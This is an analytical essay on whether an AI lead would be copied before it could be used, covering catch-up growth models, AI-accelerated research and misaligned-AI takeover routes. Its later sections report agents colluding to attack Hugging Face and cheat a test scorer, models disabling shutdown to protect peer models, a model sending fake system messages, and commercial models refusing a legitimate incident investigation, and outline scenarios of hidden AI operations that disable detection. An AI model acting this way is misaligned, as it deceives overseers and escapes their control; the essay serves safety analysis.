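Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of power, since Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and population. He also suggested that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism without fighting it. Alternatively, a government could tax a fast-growing economy to fund a secret project. This last possibility supports Christiano's view, because a state would be backing the project.

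Companies may not have to choose between secrecy and income, though. Google has long made money from its search engine without revealing how it ranks pages, and AI companies now sell their models' answers without releasing the weights. This is less safe for AI companies, because rivals can use those answers to train their own models, a method called distillation.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, political and economic competition among many groups would mostly decide the outcome of a gradual takeoff. The exceptions are a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies. The leading AI developers are now among the world's most valuable companies, so the distinction between countries and companies is less clear than it was in 2019.

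### The catch-up rule

Kokotajlo's argument and his correction can both be expressed with the Nelson–Phelps model, where *T* is the frontier, *A* the follower's technology and φ the diffusion rate:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the follower's growth rate, which is φ(*T*/*A* − 1). The further behind the follower is, the faster it grows. The leader grows at a steady rate *g*. The ratio between them stops changing when both grow at the same rate:

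φ(*T*/*A* − 1) = *g*, so *T*/*A* = 1 + *g*/φ

If the ratio is higher than this, the follower grows faster than the leader and the ratio falls. If it is lower, the ratio rises. The lag is the time the leader takes to multiply its own level by that ratio:

lag = ln(1 + *g*/φ) / *g*

The table shows what happens when the frontier starts to move ten times as fast.

| Frontier growth per year | Diffusion rate per year | Leader's level relative to follower's | Lag |
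|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 times | 16.8 years |
| 20% | 5% | 5 times | 8.0 years |
| 20% | 50% | 1.4 times | 1.7 years |

If research becomes ten times as fast and copying doesn't speed up, the lag halves, but the leader's level rises from 1.4 times the follower's to five times. Kokotajlo had roughly this situation in mind when he predicted that leaks would hardly increase. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the leader stays at 1.4 times the follower's level and the lag falls by nine-tenths.

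The advantage also takes time to build. If growth rises from 2% to 20% and the diffusion rate stays at 5%, the leader's level will be about twice the follower's after two years, 2.9 times after five and 4.1 times after ten. A short burst of rapid progress would therefore give the leader only part of this advantage.

It is hard to say whether copying will keep up with research. AI can help followers understand published methods, rewrite software and test ideas, which should speed up some kinds of copying. Building chip factories, recruiting experienced engineers and placing spies depend more on people and physical work. The diffusion rate may therefore rise much more for algorithms than for hardware.

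### When a lead feeds on itself

In the catch-up rule, the leader's growth rate doesn't depend on how far ahead it is, but in Sytsma's model it can. The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following economy: *x* for the quality of their AI technology, *z* for how widely they deploy it, and *h* for their hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means that the two are equal, 0.1 that the leader is about 10% ahead, and 0.69 that the leader's level is twice the follower's.

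Once any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = μ*y* + λ₃*h*

In the technology equation, λ₁ is the effect of the current technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14, half of the gap closes in about five years. The other term represents learning from use. The leader gains experience and data by running more AI systems, but only if it has the hardware to run them, so the equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h*.

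The deployment equation has a similar structure. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), while the follower's adoption narrows the gap (λ₂). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the shortage of hardware narrows it (τ). In the hardware equation, the leader invests part of its income advantage *y* in hardware (μ), while the follower's construction narrows the gap (λ₃). If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, *y* equals *x* + *z*.

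Two gaps that would each close on their own can widen if each adds to the other. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader is about 10% ahead in both technology and deployment. If copying closes each gap at a rate of 20% a year and the gaps don't affect each other, both almost disappear within 20 years. Now suppose each gap also adds 30% of its own size to the other each year. Each then loses 20% and gains 30%, so both grow by 10% a year. After 20 years, the leader has about twice the follower's level of technology and deployment, and 4.4 times its income.

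If each gap added only 10% to the other, both would shrink by 10% a year. In general, the gaps widen when the links between them are stronger than the forces that close them:

βρ > λ₁λ₂

In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The follower may copy successfully in both areas and still fall behind.

A shortage of hardware slows this process but may not stop it. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, copying again closes every gap at 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. With unlimited hardware, the technology and deployment gaps would double about once a year. When hardware is scarce, the technology and hardware gaps double only about every four and a half years, but they still widen because the richer leader can afford to build more data centres than the follower.

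The technology gap can also widen without help from deployment or hardware if λ₁ is positive. In that case, better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen values for most of these quantities and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21% of them, the conditions favoured convergence, so the lead would eventually fade. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening, but the leader's income averaged only about 30% more than the follower's at the end.

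The length of the head start mainly affected how large the gap became. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but hardly changed the share that favoured convergence. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows, though a larger initial lead becomes overwhelming sooner.

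These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. The simulations drew λ₁ at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, which made the technology gap self-reinforcing in about 62% of them. About 78% of those simulations reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Sytsma had to assume an answer to the main question, which is whether better AI speeds up AI research more than copying can offset.

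The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma started with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumed that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology's overall quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as an advantage after rivals had copied what they could. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2.

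Sytsma let β and ρ each vary from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured how strongly deployment improves AI or how strongly better AI increases deployment.

### Acting early

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, which he calls "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and makes its hardware harder to expand. The other, "ecosystem containment", discourages third countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table covers simulations that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap within the 20 years, and shows how often each policy prevented it.

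| Technology gap | Strength of policy | Denial | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | Weak | 3% | 0.3% |
| Self-reinforcing | Medium | 6% | 0.6% |
| Self-reinforcing | Strong | 12% | 0.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Weak | 30% | 10% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Medium | 68% | 15% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Strong | 93% | 19% |

Denial worked well when the lead grew through deployment and investment, because it weakened several of the links at once. It did little when the technology gap was self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial still prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, roughly twice as many as when it waited for a fivefold gap. The timing of strong denial mattered much less when the technology gap was not self-reinforcing. These last results come from only about 80 simulations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

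Few followers could carry out such a policy. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips because it and its allies control much of the supply chain. A follower would need similar control over something the leader could not easily replace.

The model leaves out many other things that could limit a lead. It assumes that AI can do all human work and that people can deploy it without losing control of it. It has only two economies, so the follower can't form an alliance, and it doesn't explicitly include trade. It also keeps the strength of copying constant, although followers might try harder or learn more as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that this could turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap.

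### Outgrowing the rest of the world

According to Sytsma's summary, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in his 2025 essay *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* that faster growth could give one country strategic dominance through economic size alone.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output. To produce 90%, its output has to grow 27-fold relative to the rest of the world's. At 2% relative growth a year, this will take about 166 years, which gives other countries plenty of time to copy whatever makes it grow. At 25% a year, it will take about 15 years.

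A leader may pull further ahead even if the follower eventually gets the same technology. If both follow the same path a year apart, and output on that path doubles every year, the leader produces twice as much as the follower. If output later doubles every three months, the leader produces 16 times as much, although the follower is still a year behind. In Kokotajlo's car example, the distance between the cars also grows while the time between them stays constant.

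In Sytsma's model, the gap widens because feedbacks are stronger than copying. Davidson emphasises accelerating growth, which alone can produce a very large gap even if the follower stays the same length of time behind. Such growth would make a lead of a few months more dangerous than in an ordinary economy, but only if it extended to factories, power stations and weapons as well as software. Other countries could also respond long before the leader produced 90% of the world's output.

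### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of how much AI research AI already does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced measures of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led an estimated quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

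That is a very fast increase, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it led and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To make research four times as fast this way, as in Sytsma's calculation, AI would have to do three-quarters of the work. The effect could be larger, because AI also lets researchers try ideas they would otherwise have no time for.

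Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This judgement matters because an AI that can only write code will soon have to wait for a researcher to make every decision.

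By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

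A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements are compatible if AI's help only made up for research becoming harder, but Kavukcuoglu also linked that help to faster releases. The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, although they may have been out of date by late November.

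### Do rivals accelerate too?

Google's recent progress suggests that rivals can at least keep up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model a score of 53 on the firm's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of comparable size, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. Any help that OpenAI was getting from its own AI had not prevented Google from matching Astra's score.

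Followers have also kept up when the lag is measured in months. Since April 2026, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen about twice as fast as before, yet the lag of the best open-weight models at release has shown no clear trend. The followers must therefore have sped up too, although the same lag in months now means a larger gap in points. This resembles Kokotajlo's two cars more than Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling away.

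Leading companies sell the tools that speed up research, so these tools help followers as well as leaders. Any developer with access to a good coding model can use it to write software and run experiments, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to research new model designs.

But they don't help everyone equally. A company can use its best model internally for months before selling access, and it can give its own researchers more computing power than any customer could afford. Followers with few chips can generate ideas with AI but may have to wait to test them. If these advantages become large enough to make λ₁ positive, the followers' lag should start to lengthen in months as well as in points. The first signs could appear in companies' internal measurements, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, before they appear in any comparison of released models.

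## Would an AI's own edge be copied before it could use it?

In the historical cases, a country or company held the lead and decided how to use it. An AI could hold a lead itself if it were *misaligned*, meaning it pursued aims its developer did not intend, and if it could act on those aims without permission. The developer would then be one of its opponents.

Much of the historical pattern would still apply. Rival developers would keep distilling, spying and rediscovering methods no matter who controlled the leading model, and a power station would take just as long to build. But an AI, unlike a team of engineers, can copy itself, and it might lack the restraint that helped keep the United States from using its nuclear monopoly. If a rival copied the AI, the copy might also have the same aims as the original.

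A lead of a few months would probably be too short for an AI that had to build its own industry, but it could be long enough for one that secretly gained control of an organisation with money, factories or weapons.

### Rivals with nearly equal systems

The best Chinese models trail the leaders by months, and the gaps between the leading American companies are even smaller. By the time an AI had used its edge to gain power, other developers would probably have systems almost as capable. People could use these systems to detect the AI's activities and fix the weaknesses it relied on.

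*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, suggests that people are less likely to lose control if there are several. Its models depend on how long attacks and defences each take to develop, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker.

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about defending with a weaker model. OpenAI was running a hacking test in which tens of thousands of AI agents were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The attackers were trying to cheat on the test.

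Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders accessed some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company detected the break-in with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and, with its help, worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

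GLM-5.2 was months behind the best released models in computer security. It was probably further behind the attacker, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an unreleased research prototype mainly drove the incident. A follower's model was still good enough to reconstruct an attack by a leader's model. But reconstructing an attack is easier than preventing one, and the attacking agents made little effort to hide from people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they concentrated on fooling the test's automated scorer.

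In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much a small difference in ability matters. Christiano thought an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as much military power. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 95% of the technology might have far less than 95% of the effect. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything would act.

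Recent hacking tests partly support Yudkowsky. A model slightly behind the leaders overall can be much less capable at a particular task, but that gap may not last long. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind overall but far weaker at attacking software. About a month later, another follower, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks.

### An AI as a follower in industry

An AI that led the world in software would start far behind every major state in factories, energy and weapons. China took about four decades to make a reliable fighter engine, even though it already had factories and engineers. An AI might know every published manual, but Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. The AI would have to learn from experienced people or from its own failed attempts, and a failed attempt takes much longer with an engine than with code.

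Earning money from physical products would also be slow. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* points out that a company has to refine a design, manufacture it, test it with customers and get regulatory approval, while its competitors lobby against it. According to the essay, other developers would probably catch up with the first human-level AI before it could do much of this.

Some attacks, however, require little industry. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI could defeat the whole defence by winning in a single field, if that field is enough for a takeover. It rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker and computer security as moderately so, but calls these ratings speculative. People therefore can't rely on slow industrial learning to protect them from every kind of attack.

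### Hidden skills and many copies

Rivals can copy an AI's edge only if they have access to it. They can't distil a model that its developer keeps inside the laboratory, like the prototype in the July incident. If an AI hid an ability even from its developer, its answers would contain no examples of that ability for distillers to use. The lag between released models could then be a poor measure of the AI's real lead.

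An AI's skills can also spread among its copies much faster than skills spread among people. The Huguenots' techniques were still spreading through Prussia after a century. According to Greenblatt (2026), agents in the July incident found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, and used the message board to help one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents used attack methods other agents had shared, and might have failed without them.

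Defences usually spread more slowly. GLM-5.3, for instance, could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about vaccines. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, an AI that designs it in an hour saves almost no time, because nearly all the remaining time goes to approval and production.

Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a hostile AI could spread to any server it could hack, while a defensive AI might need the owner's permission to follow it there. But a defensive AI would have advantages, such as legal access to money and workers, public trust and help from the authorities.

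Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

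That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. If the copies did skilled work, they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, since a system that needed ten times as much computing power would have only a tenth as many copies. The copies might also achieve less than the same number of people because they tend to think alike, so if one overlooks a problem, many others probably will too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name.

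Anthropic also had 45 agents work together to search software for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but they generated about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Large numbers of copies therefore help with work that divides easily, but the experiment is little evidence that cooperation makes each copy much more productive.

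### Gaining control of an organisation

An AI would need a much smaller lead if it could take over an organisation that was already powerful. Kokotajlo thought a company might gain control of a government without fighting it, and he usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company. The AI would then have to outwit the company's managers and security staff rather than outproduce the rest of the world.

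Cotra describes how this might begin inside an AI developer. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the systems that could detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, and the hidden agents recruit these models or influence their training. The agents gradually gain control of the company as it hands more of its work to AI. If governments and armies depend on the same systems by then, the agents may be able to seize military power.

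In August 2026, Cotra thought the best agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation like this within six months. She called the later steps plausible but did not say how long they would take.

Karnofsky describes a similar route, in which AIs set up an "AI headquarters", a property with servers that people can't easily shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or use a company's own data centre while appearing to do their normal work. The police would have trouble spotting a headquarters that officially belonged to a person.

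Rivals' progress matters less in scenarios where the AI acquires factories and weapons instead of building them. But the AI has to avoid detection at every step, and one careless copy of it could expose the rest. It may also have little time, since developers replace their models every few months. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model facing replacement might act as soon as it had any chance of success. Some early attempts would then fail, which would warn people.

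Replacement might not end an AI's project, though. According to Axios, the agent that created the message board in the July incident handed its work to a successor when its own computing budget was running out. An AI whose successors shared its aims would have less reason to hurry.

### Copying aims along with abilities

Stealing an AI model's weights would copy its aims as well as its abilities, because the weights produce both. The stolen American bomb design, by contrast, gave the Soviet Union weapons it controlled. If China stole a misaligned American model and ran it, there would be two misaligned AIs instead of a balance between two rivals.

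Distillation can also pass on traits, even when the training data seem harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment spreads in the same way. They trained teachers to give harmful answers on a narrow range of tasks, then had them teach students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, even when the student wrote all the training text itself and the teacher supplied only the probability that it would have chosen each word. Filtering harmful text out of the training data may therefore not be enough to make distillation safe.

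In these experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model. Chinese developers who distil American models usually start from their own models, and traits pass between different models much less readily. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured this transfer by counting the students that favoured the teacher's chosen animal more than any untreated student did.

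| Teacher and student | Students affected | Typical increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical increase is the median among the affected students. Results differ across other studies on whether number sequences can transfer a trait between model families at all. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, another Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

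Experiments that use numbers as training data probably understate the danger from real distillation, which uses ordinary language and code. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. But these experiments used small models, and a liking for cats is much simpler than a plan to escape human control. They don't show whether a long-term aim would transfer to a different model.

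Traits don't generally seem to grow stronger as models copy one another repeatedly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an experiment with seven traits, most of which faded or held steady from one round of copying to the next. In the few cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

Developers may also be able to remove a bad trait after copying it. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples of almost any single kind of task, or learning from an aligned teacher, restored a misaligned model's behaviour. But they had caused the misalignment themselves and knew how to test for it. A developer that copied an AI with a hidden aim might not realise anything was wrong.

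The fastest ways to copy an AI seem to be the most likely to copy its aims. Theft gives a rival the whole model at once, including its aims, and distillation passes on some of the original's traits. Independent research is slower but doesn't pass on traits directly, although developers using similar methods could make similar mistakes. A rival that trained its own model would therefore be a better check on the leader than one that had stolen the leader's model.

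### Would AIs from different developers cooperate?

Even AIs with different aims might work together. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies would not help people if the companies' AIs were willing to cooperate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. Each rival company that caught up would add its AIs to the side opposing humans.

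Some experiments suggest that models will help one another without being instructed to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments in which eight models from several American and Chinese developers were told about their past interactions with another model. All eight took steps to protect that model from being shut down, such as giving misleading answers or disabling the shutdown process. They did this even when they recognised that the other model had been uncooperative.

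The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human behaviour from their training data or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, so their actions need not imply any loyalty to other AIs. Whatever the cause, this would still be a problem for people relying on one of these models to shut down another.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found more variation when it tested how often models from five developers comforted, helped or protected other models. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often overall and GPT-5.5 least often. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, but Grok treated other Grok models worse. Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established a link between this kind of concern and models conspiring against people.

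In one of Cassel and colleagues' tests, two models also competed for the same computers. A Gemini model sent a Kimi model a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs, but the Kimi model usually detected such tricks.

Even identical copies of an AI can come into conflict. Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. The copies began to sabotage one another, locking each other out and disguising their own software. In another experiment, copies of Claude acting as competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The copies cooperated only when doing so served the goals Anthropic had given them.

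More capable models were often better at ending the conflict over the program. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended. In many of the successful runs, the copies removed their harmful software and asked a person to decide what to do. That would be good for people, but copies that shared an aim against human interests would have no reason to ask a person.

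AIs from different developers would probably find it harder to trust one another than copies of the same AI would, and one might gain by exposing another's plans to people. People could make this more likely by rewarding AIs that report misconduct. In the July incident, however, none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI.

### A six-month lead at three speeds

To see how these arguments fit together, suppose a misaligned AI is six months ahead of the best rival system, measured at today's pace of research. To gain a decisive advantage, it needs research that would take 12 months at today's pace, and then *P* months of other work that faster research can't shorten. *P* is 24 if the AI has to build its own industry and 4 if it takes over a powerful organisation.

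To stop it, people need a rival system as capable as the AI was at the start, and then *D* months to put defences in place. *D* is three months at first. If research runs at *s* times today's pace and rivals speed up as much as the AI does, the times are:

AI's time = 12/*s* + *P*

People's time = 6/*s* + *D*

If rivals don't speed up at all, people need nine months at any pace. These numbers are illustrative rather than forecasts.

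| Pace of research | AI builds its own industry | AI takes over an organisation | People, if rivals speed up too | People, if rivals don't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 36 months | 16 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 28 months | 8 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 25.2 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 9 months |

An AI that has to build its own industry is too slow, in every case, to finish before people are ready. An AI that takes over an organisation is also too slow if rivals speed up with it. If rivals don't speed up, it finishes before people are ready when research runs at three or ten times today's pace.

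The time people need to install defences matters even more. When rivals keep up, the AI finishes first only if *D* is greater than *P* + 6/*s*. For an AI taking over an organisation, defences would have to take more than 10 months to install at today's pace, 6 months at three times the pace, or 4.6 months at ten times. If they took a year, the AI would finish first at all three speeds.

The size of the original lead matters less as research speeds up. At ten times today's pace, halving the lead from six months to three would give people only about nine extra days. Installing defences a month sooner would help more than three times as much.

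These results depend on people noticing the threat in time and on the rival system being good enough to stop an AI that has kept improving. Yudkowsky would probably reject the second assumption. The rival system must also be willing to help people. If it had inherited the AI's aims or decided to cooperate with it, faster copying would strengthen the AI instead of stopping it.
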